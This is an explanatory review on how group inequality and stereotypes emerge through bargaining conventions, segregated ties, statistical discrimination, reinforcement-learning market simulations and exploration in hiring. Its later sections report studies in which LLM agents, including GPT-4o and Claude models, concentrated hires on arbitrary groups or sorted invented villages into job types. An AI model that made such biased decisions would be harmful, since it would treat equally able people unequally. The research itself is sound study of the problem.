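Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the Red King effect with people playing for real money. They ran 14 sessions, each with eight participants randomly assigned to a majority of six or a minority of two. Participants bargained only with members of the other group, so the two minority members played in all 100 rounds, while each majority member played in about 33.

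Participants could choose only 4 or 6. The researchers left out 5 because people in laboratories are strongly drawn to equal splits. They also didn't tell participants about the groups, so that any difference would come from how often people played and not from feelings about insiders and outsiders. Everyone received $7 plus their average winnings from five randomly chosen rounds. Ten sessions took place online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and four in a laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, with no significant difference between the two.

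| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Members per session | 2 | 6 |
| Average rounds played | 100 | 33 |
| Low demands in the last 20 rounds | 69% | 50% |

In the first 20 rounds, the groups differed by only 2 percentage points in how often they asked for 4, the more accommodating demand. By the last 20 rounds they differed by 19 points, and minority members were earning less on average. Results varied a lot between sessions. The minority asked for 4 more often in nine of the 14 sessions, and in seven of those the gap was more than 25 points. In one session, minority members always asked for 4 at the end, while majority members did so 8% of the time. In another, the majority asked for 4 more often, at 71% compared with 30% for the minority.

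Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. They report a *p*-value of 0.04, but the mean and variance they give produce that value in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. They also estimate that an experiment of this size had only a 58% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed.

All 14 sessions had six people against two, so there were no equal groups for comparison, and minority members had three times as much practice as majority members by the end. If practice makes anybody more cautious, that could explain why the minority asked for less, even if the majority never took advantage of their caution. In fact, majority members often did not ask for 6 when most of the minority was asking for 4, perhaps because they disliked unequal results or wanted to play safe.

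No published replication seems to exist, and O'Connor mentions no other experiment on group size in her 2022 survey. The evidence for the cultural Red King effect is therefore strong in models, modest in the laboratory and absent in the field. Removing the equal split also makes it hard to know how often the effect would appear where people can agree to share.

### Better-connected groups

A group can also adapt too quickly because its members have little information. *Communication Networks in Markets* (Gallo, 2020) models buyers and sellers who hear about past deals through their social ties. Those with few ties hear about few deals, so they can easily mistake a fluke for a trend.

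This difference can be large. In the demand game with 3, 5 and 7, a person does better asking for 3 than for 5 when more than 40% of partners ask for 7. Suppose partners normally ask for 5 but ask for 7 by mistake one time in 20. A person who hears about two deals will ask for 3 if either involved a mistake, which happens about 10% of the time. A person who hears about ten deals will ask for 3 only if at least five involved mistakes, which happens less than once in 10,000 times.

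In Gallo's model, everyone in a group gets the same terms, which the least connected members determine, so a few members with excellent contacts can't protect the rest. Groups do better if they have many ties, spread evenly. Gallo tested this in the laboratory by assigning people to different networks, and O'Connor reports that groups with fewer connections did less well on average. In the earlier *Bargaining and social structure* (2011), Gallo applied the model to New York's wholesale fish market, where sellers charged Asian buyers less than White ones. He reported that the price gap is consistent with the model's predictions about social ties, though that doesn't rule out other causes.

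This complicates the effect of size, since a small, close-knit minority may hold out better than a large majority whose members rarely talk to each other. But more ties don't necessarily benefit everyone in a group. In the simulations of *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily*, a minority became more visible than the majority when people mostly formed ties across group lines, but a few of its members received most of that visibility.

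### When groups keep to themselves

The Red King effect persists even when a minority deals more often with its own members. Bruner checked this with a minority of 20%. When people meet at random, minority members meet the majority in 80% of their encounters, and majority members meet the minority in 20% of theirs. If encounters within each group replace a fifth of these cross-group encounters, the figures become 64% and 16%. The ratio is still four to one, so an unequal convention is just as likely to emerge. The minority loses less from it, but only because its members deal with the majority less often.

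Separation can also preserve a gap that began for other reasons. The economists Bowles and Sethi showed this in a 2006 working paper that extended earlier work by Glenn Loury, and the three published a version together in 2014. In their model, each generation decides whether to learn a skill, which is easier for people who know others who have it. The two groups have the same abilities and employers treat them alike, but one group starts out less skilled, for example because of past discrimination.

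Let *η* be the degree of segregation, meaning the share of a person's ties that are always with their own group. The other ties form at random across the whole population. If *s* is the skilled share of a person's own group and *S* is the skilled share of the population, the skilled share of that person's ties is *ηs* + (1 − *η*)*S*.

In a simplified case, learning the skill is worthwhile if at least half of a person's ties are skilled. At first, everyone in group A has the skill and nobody in group B does. If B makes up 20% of the population, then *S* is 0.8. At 50% segregation, only 40% of a B member's ties are skilled, so no later generation of B learns the skill. At 30% segregation, 56% are skilled, so the gap closes in one generation.

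| Group B's share of the population | 30% segregation | 50% segregation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Both groups become skilled | Gap persists |
| 50% | Gap persists | Gap persists |
| 80% | Neither group stays skilled | Gap persists |

The bottom row shows that integration can close a gap by leaving both groups without the skill. If B makes up 80% of the population, then at 30% segregation only 44% of an A member's ties are skilled, so A stops learning the skill too. In the middle row, the gap persists at any level of segregation above zero.

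Bowles and Sethi found the same pattern in their fuller model. Above some level of integration, group inequality can't last. That level doesn't consistently rise or fall as the disadvantaged group's share of the population grows. Crossing it leads to high skill for everyone only if that share is small enough.

The model depends on whom people know, and addresses are a poor measure of that. *Social capital II*, a 2022 analysis of US social network data, compared people's friendships with the mix of people around them. People of low socioeconomic status befriended richer people in their ZIP code at a rate 17% lower than that mix would predict. In religious groups, the rate was slightly higher than predicted. A mixed neighbourhood may therefore be less integrated than it looks, though the paper notes that segregation within ZIP codes could explain part of the difference.

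### When equal treatment closes the gap

Suppose an employer's software sets salaries for the greens, who have learned to ask for 7, and the yellows, who have learned to ask for 3. If it ignores these requests and pays everyone 5 for the same job, the pay gap closes at once. If it grants every request that fits the budget, it also applies one rule to everyone, but the yellows still get 3.

Hiding which group people belong to can also help. Bruner found that with a 25% minority, the Red King effect lasted only while people identified their partner's group correctly more than 95% of the time. Below that level, the equal split became overwhelmingly likely. A hiring platform that hid both group membership and indirect clues to it during pay negotiations might therefore stop an unequal convention from forming.

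Neither approach does much about segregated ties. Employers in the model of Bowles, Loury and Sethi already treat both groups alike. Software that hired every skilled applicant and nobody else would make no mistakes in either group, but in the example with a 20% minority, the gap would still last forever at 50% segregation, though it would close at 30%. Loury concludes that as long as social segregation continues, the effects of past discrimination can persist indefinitely without some racially egalitarian intervention.

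Loury counts any policy that explicitly aims at more equal outcomes between racial groups as such an intervention, even if it doesn't treat individuals differently by race. *Segregation, Education Cost, and Group Inequality* (2023) adds the cost of education to the model. In the example, suppose cheaper training for everyone made the skill worth learning for anyone with at least 35% skilled ties, instead of half. The gap would close at 50% segregation, where 40% of Group B's ties are skilled, but remain at 60% segregation, where only 32% are.

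## How predictions about a group become true of its members

In the segregation model, employers treated the two groups alike, and the gap came from whom people knew. Employers' expectations can produce a similar gap even among people with identical abilities and contacts. If employers doubt that members of a group are trained, those members have less reason to train, so fewer do, and the doubt turns out to be correct. Software predictions of how people will perform can have the same effect.

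### Two beliefs that both come true

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, built a well-known model of this process based on statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by their group's average because information about the individual is poor.

Employers in the model fill two jobs. Anyone can do the basic one, but only trained workers can do the better one well. Workers decide whether to train before they meet an employer. Training costs vary from person to person, but they have the same distribution in both groups. Employers can't see who has trained. They see a worker's group and test result, and have a belief, *π*, about the share of that group that is trained.

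An employer promotes a worker to the better job if

*π* · *q* · *G* ≥ (1 − *π*) · *u* · *L*

where *G* is the gain from promoting a trained worker, *L* is the loss from promoting an untrained one, and *q* and *u* are the chances that a trained and an untrained worker would get this test result. The lower *π* is, the better the result a worker needs.

A worker trains if

*c* ≤ *W* · (*P*ₜ − *P*ᵤ)

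where *c* is the cost of training, *W* is what the better job is worth to the worker, and *P*ₜ and *P*ᵤ are the chances of promotion with and without training. In equilibrium, the share of workers who train must match the belief that led employers to set their standard.

Both conditions are easy to solve if the test has only three results, as in one of Coate and Loury's examples. Suppose trained workers pass 40% of the time and get an unclear result the other 60%. Untrained workers fail 80% of the time and get an unclear result the other 20%. The better job is worth 10 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The employer gains 1 by promoting a trained worker and loses 3 by promoting an untrained one.

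Employers will promote everyone who passes and nobody who fails, so they only have to decide about workers with unclear results. Promoting those workers is worthwhile if 0.6*π* × 1 is at least 0.2(1 − *π*) × 3, which is true when at least half the group is trained.

If workers expect employers to accept unclear results, training raises their chance of promotion from 20% to 100%. That increase is worth 8 to them, so 80% of workers train, and employers are right to accept unclear results. If workers expect employers to reject unclear results, training raises their chance only from 0% to 40%. That increase is worth 4, so 40% train, and employers are right to reject unclear results. Employers can therefore accept unclear results from one group, greens or yellows, and reject them from the other, and be correct about both groups.

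| | Greens (unclear results accepted) | Yellows (unclear results rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who train | 80% | 40% |
| Trained workers promoted | 100% | 40% |
| Untrained workers promoted | 20% | 0% |
| Share of whole group promoted | 84% | 16% |

An auditor who checked only whether the employers' beliefs were accurate would find nothing wrong, because 80% of greens and 40% of yellows really are trained. But comparing error rates would show that employers turn away 60% of trained yellows and no trained greens.

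A single employer can't fix this by accepting yellows' unclear results. Yellows decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so that employer would lose money without changing yellows' decisions. But if all employers accepted yellows' unclear results and more yellows trained in response, both sides would gain. More yellows would get the better job, and employers would have more trained people to choose from.

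### What a quota does

Coate and Loury also found that a government requirement for employers to promote the same share of each group can remove the bad equilibrium or make it worse.

Suppose yellows are 10% of the workforce in the example, and employers now have to close the gap between the greens' promotion rate of 84% and the yellows' rate of 16%. They could turn away greens with unclear results, but there are many such greens and 92% of them are trained, so promoting more yellows costs less. Promoting every yellow with an unclear result raises the yellows' rate to 52%, and employers reach 84% by also promoting two-thirds of the yellows who fail.

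Yellows now have less reason to train, because an untrained yellow has a 73% chance of promotion. Only 27% of the next cohort train, so employers have to promote even more of those who fail. The process settles when 20% of yellows are trained and employers promote three-quarters of those who fail. Employers then promote 84% of each group, as the quota requires, but they correctly believe that yellows are less likely to be trained than before the quota. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. If the government withdrew the quota, employers would reject unclear results again and training among yellows would return to 40%.

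Now suppose that the better job is worth 5 instead of 10 and that promoting an untrained worker loses 1 instead of 3. Without a quota, 40% of greens and 20% of yellows train, and employers accept unclear results from any group in which at least 25% are trained. Employers promote 52% of greens. Under the quota, they match that rate for yellows by accepting all their unclear results and promoting only a quarter of those who fail. Training is still worth 3 to a yellow, so 30% of the next cohort of yellows train. Because that is above 25%, employers will still accept unclear results from yellows if the quota is removed, and the share of yellows who train will rise permanently to 40%.

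The quota backfires in the first case because employers already promote so many greens that they can match the rate only by promoting most of the yellows who fail. Coate and Loury suggest, as a rough rule, that quotas will remove the stereotype if employers can learn little from the test about who has trained, or if the average worker would not find training worthwhile even with the strongest incentives the model allows. They also show that a modest quota can widen a skill gap when there is no false stereotype, for example when worse schools have made training harder for one group.

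Coate and Loury would generally rather pay disadvantaged workers who reach the better job than pay employers for promoting them. Paying workers makes training more attractive whatever standard employers set for promotion, while paying employers encourages them to lower that standard, which carries the same risk as a quota. But paying workers does nothing if employers promote nobody from the group, because then nobody expects to receive the money. In that case, Coate and Loury think a quota may be the only option.

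A simpler remedy would be to require the same standard for both groups, which would give both the same reason to train. Coate and Loury set this aside because a regulator usually can't see everything an employer saw. Screening software could change that by recording every score and the threshold applied to it. But the remedy would work only if the scores measured individuals. If a model has already lowered yellows' scores because of their group, applying one threshold to everyone preserves the stereotype.

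### A market that has to guess what people will bring

Coate and Loury's employers hold correct beliefs in equilibrium, but the model doesn't show how someone who starts with no belief about either group would learn to distinguish them. More recent studies simulate this process with reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and gradually favors those that earn more reward. Vezhnevets, Bakker and colleagues (2021) found that learning agents that chose partners for a game came to discriminate statistically, depending partly on bias in their training.

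In *Unequal Norms Emerge Under Coordination Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Gelpí and Cunningham (2023) simulate the people being predicted as learners too. Their agents can chop wood, mine stone, build houses, and buy or sell wood and stone. Each agent is good at one of chopping, mining and building, and bad at the other two. To sell, an agent must go through a "market decider", a separate neural network that predicts whether the agent is bringing wood or stone. If the prediction is right, the agent sells two units, and the agent and the decider earn 1 point each. If it is wrong, there is no sale and the decider loses a point.

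The decider sees only a 16-digit code for each agent. Three of the digits show which of three groups the agent belongs to, and others identify the individual. Most agents are choppers in one group, miners in another, and builders in the third. The decider could therefore learn what each agent is good at or what each group's members are usually good at.

Tang and colleagues compared a decider that learned to predict with one that guessed at random. They also varied the majority's share from 50% to 90% and the population from 64 to 256. Each combination was run 30 times, for a total of 900 simulations. They focused on minority specialists, meaning miners in the mostly chopping group and choppers in the mostly mining group.

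When the decider guessed at random, minority specialists spent 51 percentage points more of their time on the work they did well than on their group's usual work. When the decider learned to predict, they spent 6 points more on their group's usual work, although individual runs varied a lot. They also earned less than under random guessing, while majority specialists and the agents as a whole earned more. Minority specialists were most likely to do work that didn't match their skills when the population was large and their own share was small.

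The design had two weaknesses. Random guessing is a low baseline, since almost any useful prediction would raise total sales. And all agents with the same group and skill shared one neural network, so no miner could develop her own strategy. Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2025) addressed both in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*. They gave every agent its own network and first checked whether the decider could learn about individuals when the codes revealed nothing about skill.

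In the first study, the decider's predictions matched the agents' skills 95% of the time. A larger population slowed the learning but didn't prevent it.

### Why the label comes first

In the second study, Gelpí and colleagues made the group digits informative. Half of each group shared one specialty, and the other half was divided equally between the other two, so the group where chopping was most common had twice as many choppers as miners. The decider could still see each agent's individual code and had the same network as before, so it could still learn each agent's specialty.

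The decider learned the label first because it had far more examples of each label than of each agent. Suppose there are 300 agents in three equal groups and each has tried to sell once. The decider has seen 100 attempts from each group but only one from each agent. With 600 agents, it would have seen 200 attempts from each group but still only one from each agent. A larger population slows the decider's learning about individuals without making the label harder to learn.

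The agents are learning too. A miner in the mostly chopping group gets stone 75% of the time when she mines and wood 25% of the time when she chops, so collecting two units takes her an average of 2.7 turns for stone and 8 for wood. If a sale fails, she keeps her goods and can try again. The table shows how many turns she needs on average to earn a point, leaving out houses, which she manages to build only one time in 20.

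| How often the decider expects stone from her | Turns per point from stone | Turns per point from wood |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.7 | 28.0 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 12.7 | 9.1 |

Once the decider expects stone from her less than about 15% of the time, she does better by bringing wood. She then earns less than half what she could earn if the decider knew her skill. Her wood sales also add to the evidence that members of her group bring wood, and the decider no longer sees anything that would reveal she is a miner. This is behavioural confirmation, in which people come to act as others expect, so the expectation looks correct.

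The simulated agents behaved similarly. Minority specialists did the work they were good at less often than agents in the first study, by 21 percentage points when collecting and 11 when selling. Majority specialists did it slightly more often. In populations of 100 agents, the decider mostly predicted minority specialists' own skill, but in populations of 600 it almost always predicted their group's usual product.

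As in the earlier simulations, the majority gained and the minority lost. But this time total earnings were slightly lower than in the comparison condition, where the decider had learned to recognise individuals. Using the label still produced higher total earnings than random guessing. A firm could therefore be right that its predictive model improves on its old process, even if a more careful process would serve both the firm and the minority better.

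### When everyone has been replaced

In the third study, Gelpí and colleagues tested whether stereotyping could outlast the real difference between the groups. They continued the simulations from the second study but replaced 20% of the agents at a time with new ones, who were equally likely to be choppers or miners whatever their label. The real difference shrank with each replacement and finally disappeared, yet the decider's predictions and the agents' behaviour both became more stereotyped. New miners in the group that had been mostly choppers found that only wood sold reliably, so they learned to bring it.

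After replacing every agent, the researchers replaced the decider with an untrained one. The new decider had never seen the original agents, and the groups no longer differed in skill, but it formed the same expectations as its predecessor because the agents it learned from still followed the old pattern. Together, the agents earned considerably less than in the second study because more of them were doing work that didn't match their skills.

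The pattern survived because the researchers never replaced the agents and the decider at the same time, so one side could always pass it on to the other. The same could happen when a company replaces a biased model with one trained on recent data. If people have already adapted to the old model, the new one will learn from their adapted behaviour.

### People in the same task

Older experimental evidence suggests that expectations change people's behaviour. Gelpí and colleagues describe a study by Skrypnek and Snyder in which male and female students negotiated how to divide stereotypically masculine and feminine tasks without seeing each other. Men assigned more masculine tasks to a partner they believed was male. In the next round, women whose partners had taken them for men chose more masculine tasks for themselves.

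Gelpí and colleagues tested whether people would behave like the simulated agents. They recruited 447 adults online and analysed data from about 424. Roughly half played a minority specialist for 200 turns, with a decider whose predictions came from a recorded simulation. When the decider mostly predicted that these participants would bring the resource they were bad at collecting, their odds of bringing the one they were good at were about a tenth of the odds for participants whose skill it predicted. The difference grew in later turns.

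The other participants played the decider for 150 turns and guessed what colored aliens would bring. Each alien's color showed its group, and a pattern of 12 pixels identified the individual. Participants' odds of predicting an alien's skill correctly were about seven times higher for majority specialists than for minority ones.

They also treated what they saw as evidence of ability. Those who saw the aliens after all the replacements overestimated the share of a group's members with its supposed skill by an average of 19 percentage points. Of those who played the decider, 41% thought the aliens' world was very or somewhat fair and 13% thought it was somewhat unfair.

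Participants also completed three questionnaires about inequality. How strongly they defended existing social arrangements (system justification) or favored group hierarchies (social dominance orientation) made no meaningful difference to how much they stereotyped. This supports the researchers' view that people don't need a biased motive to keep such a pattern going. The researchers also predicted no effect for the third questionnaire, about social justice, but people who scored higher on it distinguished less between majority and minority specialists. This was only because they made more mistakes about the majority, as they were no more accurate about the minority.

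The human study is weaker evidence for the full loop than it may seem. Participants dealt with recordings, so those playing miners couldn't change the decider's expectations, and those playing the decider couldn't change the aliens' behaviour. The experiment shows that people respond to each side of the loop in the expected way, but not that groups of people would create and maintain the loop themselves. With 300 aliens and only 150 turns, at least 225 aliens appeared once or not at all, so participants playing the decider had little chance to judge individuals, and colour was almost the only useful clue.

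### Equal skill, unequal wages

In the models so far, either workers end up with different skills or some stop using the skills they have. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024) models candidates who are equally productive throughout but whose wages can still differ. A firm and a candidate bargain over a surplus of 1, the value created if the candidate takes the job. Each is equally likely to make the first offer. If the other side refuses, the two can keep bargaining over a smaller surplus or leave and wait for a new match at a cost.

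People decide whether to accept an offer based on what they expect to get elsewhere. Suppose everyone expects one type of candidate to settle for little. A candidate of that type who walks away will meet another firm with the same expectation, so accepting a low offer is rational. Firms that expect this have no reason to offer more. Each side would carry out its threat to hold out or leave, so the arrangement is an equilibrium.

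Under Kamp and Fish's theorem, one type can get about 71% of the surplus and the other about 8% if each refusal shrinks the surplus by 10%, the two types are equally common, and the parameter for leaving and finding another match is 0.4. Equal wages are also an equilibrium under these conditions, and the theorem doesn't show which equilibrium a market is more likely to reach.

Kamp and Fish then looked at how a standard learning algorithm could arrive at unequal splits. In a two-round version, a firm and a candidate both adjusted their offers in response to results. The firm always started by offering half, but the candidate could end up with almost nothing or almost everything, depending on the candidate's own starting strategy. With offers in steps of 5%, the candidate would get either 5% or 95%. Two equally skilled candidates using the same negotiating software with different initial settings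 could therefore get very different wages.

This doesn't yet explain a gap between social categories. Kamp and Fish define a type of candidate by its bargaining strategy, and their model doesn't tie any strategy to gender or race. That link has to come from something else, such as a norm that discourages women from negotiating (one of their examples) or an inequitable convention that people have already learned. If there were such a link, comparing qualifications wouldn't explain why wages differ, because the qualifications would be the same.

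### Favoring one's own group without a reason

The market decider learned to use a label that was useful at first. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* (Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would distinguish between groups when the label had never been useful. The researchers trained eight red and eight blue agents to collect colored resources and then meet in pairs. A pair earned more if their collections were similar. The agents' own colors had no effect on what any agent could earn.

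Agents spent some of their time only with their own color and some in mixed groups, and the researchers varied how mixed those groups were. From time to time, they copied an agent and gave the copy a choice between approaching a red agent and a blue one. Agents preferred their own color, although the researchers hadn't built in this preference. The preference was strongest in agents that had never met the other group. It faded as training continued in agents that had any contact with the other group.

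The bias was highest when a wall kept the groups apart but let them see each other. It disappeared when the layout made most meetings happen between members of different groups. It was smaller when the two groups' colors were more alike, and larger when agents had trouble telling one unrewarding member of the other group from the rest.

Experience reduced the bias here but strengthened it in the wood and stone market, probably because of what agents could learn from a meeting. A red agent could earn as much by approaching a blue agent as by approaching another red one, whatever it had expected, so the meeting corrected its expectation. In that market, a miner usually earned nothing by defying the decider's prediction, and complying confirmed it. More contact should therefore help only if people can do well when they defy others' expectations.

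LLM agents may have a similar bias. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lee (2026) in which LLM agents directed more trust-building actions towards members of their own group. In their simulations, Caticha and colleagues gave 100 agents arbitrary labels and made some of them more receptive to messages from their own group. Depending on how strong and common this bias was, the population split either along the labels or into camps unrelated to them. Testing agents one at a time could reveal the bias, but not which split would result.

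### From toy markets to deployed systems

The market decider stands for society's general beliefs about a group, so no single product matches it exactly. The closest match would be a system that predicts what a person is suited to, rewards the person for following that prediction, and is later trained on what the person did. A job platform could work this way. Suppose it mostly shows care jobs to women and warehouse jobs to men, and employers reply more often to applicants who fit that pattern. A woman who would be good at warehouse work may get few replies and apply for care jobs instead, and the platform would then record her as another woman who prefers care work. Course recommendations in schools could have a similar effect if students learn mainly what the system has predicted they will be good at.

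In the police data loop, predictions lead to more patrols and so more recorded arrests, even if no one in the area behaves differently. Behavioural confirmation occurs when a prediction changes how the people it describes behave. Showing that each effect occurs requires different evidence, and correcting the records would remove only the first.

The loop is probably stronger in the simulations than in practice. The decider's only information about an agent is its code, while a hiring system usually has a CV, test results or samples of work. Better evidence about an individual reduces the label's influence on the decision. If the test in Coate and Loury's example never gave an unclear result, employers' beliefs about the group would make no difference. The agents also have only one market to sell to, while a person whom one employer misjudges can often try another.

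Other features of the simulation may make the effect weaker than it is in reality. The agents can return to their original specialty at any time, but someone who gave up mathematics at 15 can't easily become an engineer at 25. Rumors about a system may also discourage people who have never used it, even if the system is accurate.

The loop would be difficult to detect from a deployed system's accuracy, because behavioural confirmation makes predictions more accurate. Researchers would need to change the predictions for reasons unrelated to people's abilities and see whether people's behaviour changed. Coate and Loury point out that an employer who understood the problem could test whether a belief about a group was justified by trying different promotion standards. If more yellows trained after the employer began to accept their unclear results, the employer's earlier strictness would partly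 explain why they hadn't trained before.

Researchers could randomly assign some users of a job platform to recommendations that ignored gender and anything closely correlated with it, while the rest received the ordinary recommendations. They would first test everyone's skills, then track which courses people took and which jobs they applied for. If women with warehouse skills kept using them when the recommendations ignored gender but moved towards care work under the ordinary system, the predictions would be changing behaviour. The researchers could then train a separate model on each group's later records. If the model trained on the ordinary system's records linked gender to type of work more strongly, the change in behaviour would have fed into the next round of predictions.

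## How decision-makers who learn from each other narrow their choices

A firm that doubts whether a group's members can do a job could hire some of them and find out. Some of the hires may fail, but a firm that avoids the group gets no evidence that could remove its doubts. Hiring to find out is a form of what researchers call exploration, which means choosing an uncertain option to learn about it. The alternative, exploitation, means choosing whatever has worked best so far. A common model of this trade-off is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler learns about a machine only by playing it, just as a firm learns about a group only by hiring from it.

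### How an unlucky start can end the learning

Suppose 90% of greens and 90% of yellows would do well in a job, but the firm doesn't know this. It estimates each group's success rate as (successes + 1) / (hires + 2), which gives 50% before any hires. It always hires from the group with the higher estimate. The table shows one possible outcome.

| | Result | Estimate for greens | Estimate for yellows |
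|---|---|---|---|
| Before any hires | | 50% | 50% |
| First hire: a yellow | Fails | 50% | 33% |
| Second hire: a green | Succeeds | 67% | 33% |
| Third hire: a green | Succeeds | 75% | 33% |

The estimate for yellows can't change until the firm hires another yellow, and the firm won't consider that unless the estimate for greens falls to 33%. After the second hire, the chance that it ever falls that far is about one in a thousand. A single failure, which had a 10% chance of occurring, has therefore almost certainly excluded yellows permanently.

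The firm has no reason to notice, because about 90% of its hires do well, which is as good as it could have done by hiring yellows. Its records contain one yellow, who failed, and no results for the yellows it turned away, so nobody can calculate the yellows' false negative rate. A developer who trained a model on the records and tested it on past hires would be testing almost entirely on greens.

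The firm can correct overestimates more easily than underestimates because it learns about a group by hiring its members. If it thinks too highly of greens, it hires them and discovers the mistake. It doesn't hire yellows when it thinks too little of them, so the mistakes that persist tend to be the ones that keep people out. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, proposed this as a source of false stereotypes. Earlier explanations had stressed people's motives, the limits of their thinking and gaps in their information.

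### Ten managers and ten equal groups

If ten firms each learn alone, their luck will differ, so some will favor greens and others yellows. A yellow whom one firm turns away can then try another. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, a manuscript dated September 2025, Gao and Bai tested what happens when decision-makers pool their experience.

Ten managers repeatedly chose which of ten groups to hire from, and each hire either succeeded or failed. In the sharing condition, every manager saw complete and accurate records of all ten managers' choices and results, while in the other condition managers saw only their own. Gao and Bai also varied how good the groups were. In one version all the groups were equally good, with a success rate of 90% in the simulations, and in the other one group was the best.

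The experiment used three kinds of manager. The first was a simulated Bayesian learner, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. For each group, it keeps a range of success rates that fit the evidence so far. Every round, it draws one value at random from each range and hires from the group with the highest draw. A group it knows little about has a wide range, so the learner still hires from that group sometimes. This makes it much less likely to get stuck than the firm in the example above.

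The second kind of manager was GPT-4o, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2024, and the third was human. Gao and Bai recruited 2,000 people online, put them in committees of ten, and paid them a cent for each successful hire. The groups were icons of different colors, so participants had no existing stereotypes about them.

Gao and Bai used entropy to measure how evenly the hires were spread across groups. Entropy is highest when every group gets the same share. The last two columns of the table convert their figures into a number of groups. A figure of 3, for example, means hires were as concentrated as if managers had hired equally from three groups and hired no one from the other seven.

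| Managers | Rounds | Extra successes from sharing when one group was best | Groups in use when all were equal: learning alone | Groups in use when all were equal: sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learners | 1,000 | 2.1% | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o agents | 200 | 4.8% | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| People | 50 | 17.0% | 8.5 | 3.0 |

Sharing helped when one group really was better. Bayesian learners that shared, for instance, found the best group about 170 rounds sooner. When all the groups were equal, sharing brought no extra successes, but managers who shared still converged on a few groups. GPT-4o agents that shared made about 80% of their hires from a single group, while agents that learned alone made between 5% and 15% from each group. In over 78% of the human sessions, one group received more than half of the hires in the final round. Even the Bayesian learners gave some groups less than 1% of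 hires.

When managers share what they learn, a few early failures with one manager lower a group's standing with all ten, whereas the group would lose only that manager's jobs if each manager learned alone. Sharing also lets the managers collect evidence ten times as fast, so they become confident and stop exploring sooner.

The effect of sharing depended heavily on the managers' expectations. In further simulations, Gao and Bai gave the Bayesian learners different starting beliefs about all ten groups. If the learners expected 90% of hires to succeed, sharing reduced entropy by only 3%. With neutral expectations, it reduced entropy by 11%. If they expected only 10% to succeed, it reduced entropy by 99%, so nearly every hire came from the same group. The first group they hired from did far better than they had expected, so they had little reason to try another. Sharing had less effect when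 there were more groups to choose from or when managers explored more.

### How far these results reach

The entropy figures combine the hires of all ten managers. Ten managers who each hired from only one group would therefore look perfectly fair if each had a different favorite. This seems to be part of what happened. After the hiring game, participants divided 100 imaginary jobs among the groups based on how productive they thought each group was. Where all the groups were equal, 30.5% of the people who had learned alone gave every job to one group, compared with 19.9% of those who had shared. People who learned alone still formed false beliefs about the groups, but those beliefs differed from person to person and partly cancelled out across the market.

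The display may also have contributed to the human result, because it showed how many successes and failures each group had. A group with 45 successes and 5 failures has the same success rate as one with 9 successes and 1 failure, but it looks more impressive. Participants who shared information were about four times as likely to mention the "highest" group when explaining their choices, and nearly twice as likely to mention numbers. One wrote that they "watched which one the other people were voting for". Some of the narrowing may therefore have occurred because participants followed popular choices, and showing only success rates might have reduced it.

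Gao and Bai conclude that the AI agents produced the most inequality, but the three experiments are hard to compare because they ran for different numbers of rounds. The researchers also set GPT-4o to give the least random answers it could. At that setting, ten copies of the model with almost the same information will tend to give the same answer, so the ten managers acted more like one manager than ten independent ones. With simple instructions, the model often cycled through the groups in order or stuck with one regardless of the results, and Gao and Bai revised the prompt until the model balanced exploration and exploitation in test runs.

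Real employers rarely see the results of each other's hires, and they know more about an applicant than a color. Gao and Bai mention research on Mexican migrants in the United States as a possible real-world parallel. The migrants started out in varied occupations but clustered in a few as they relied more on each other to find work. This research concerns what workers learn from each other, so it is little evidence about employers. The closest match to the sharing condition may be a software vendor that trains one screening model on the hiring results of all its clients, which would pool the clients' experience even if they had never spoken to each other.

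### Newer models and four invented villages

A single AI agent can also narrow its choices over a long series of decisions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, asked LLMs to act as hiring consultants for a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four invented villages. It chose an applicant and then learned whether that person was a good fit. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

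The 20 occupations fell into four types according to how competent and how warm people consider their workers. Doctors, for example, rank high on both and janitors low on both. Wu and colleagues measured how strongly each model sorted villages into job types. Their index is 0 if each village's hires are spread equally across the four types and 2 if each village works in only one type. Random assignment gives 0.25 rather than 0 because each village gets only about ten hires.

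| Decision-maker | Sorting index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People, in an earlier experiment with the same game | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, asked to reason first | 0.89 |
| Average of the newest models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked to answer directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

In an example from Tech Brew, a technology news outlet, a model hired someone from one village as a doctor who, purely by chance, was a poor fit. After learning this, the model stopped hiring people from that village as doctors and made them janitors instead.

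In every model family tested, newer and larger models sorted more than older and smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times Claude 3 Haiku's. Newer models usually do better than older ones on single-question tests about familiar stereotypes, so a developer who relied on those tests would think the problem was shrinking. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently.

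Wu and colleagues compared separate runs of the game to check whether the villages' names caused the sorting, for example because "Tufa" sounded like a doctor's village. For most models, the jobs each village got varied between runs about as much as they did for people, which suggests that early results drove the pattern. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered directly, its assignments varied much less, so its very high index probably reflects some fixed association with the names or their order as well as learning.

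The models sorted groups less when they had better information about individuals. In a version about resettling refugees in Canadian cities, Wu and colleagues gave the models each person's age and education as well as their ethnic group. Most models then sorted the groups about as little as random assignment would, although Claude and Gemini stayed at around 0.6. Information about hair color and tattoo shape reduced sorting less.

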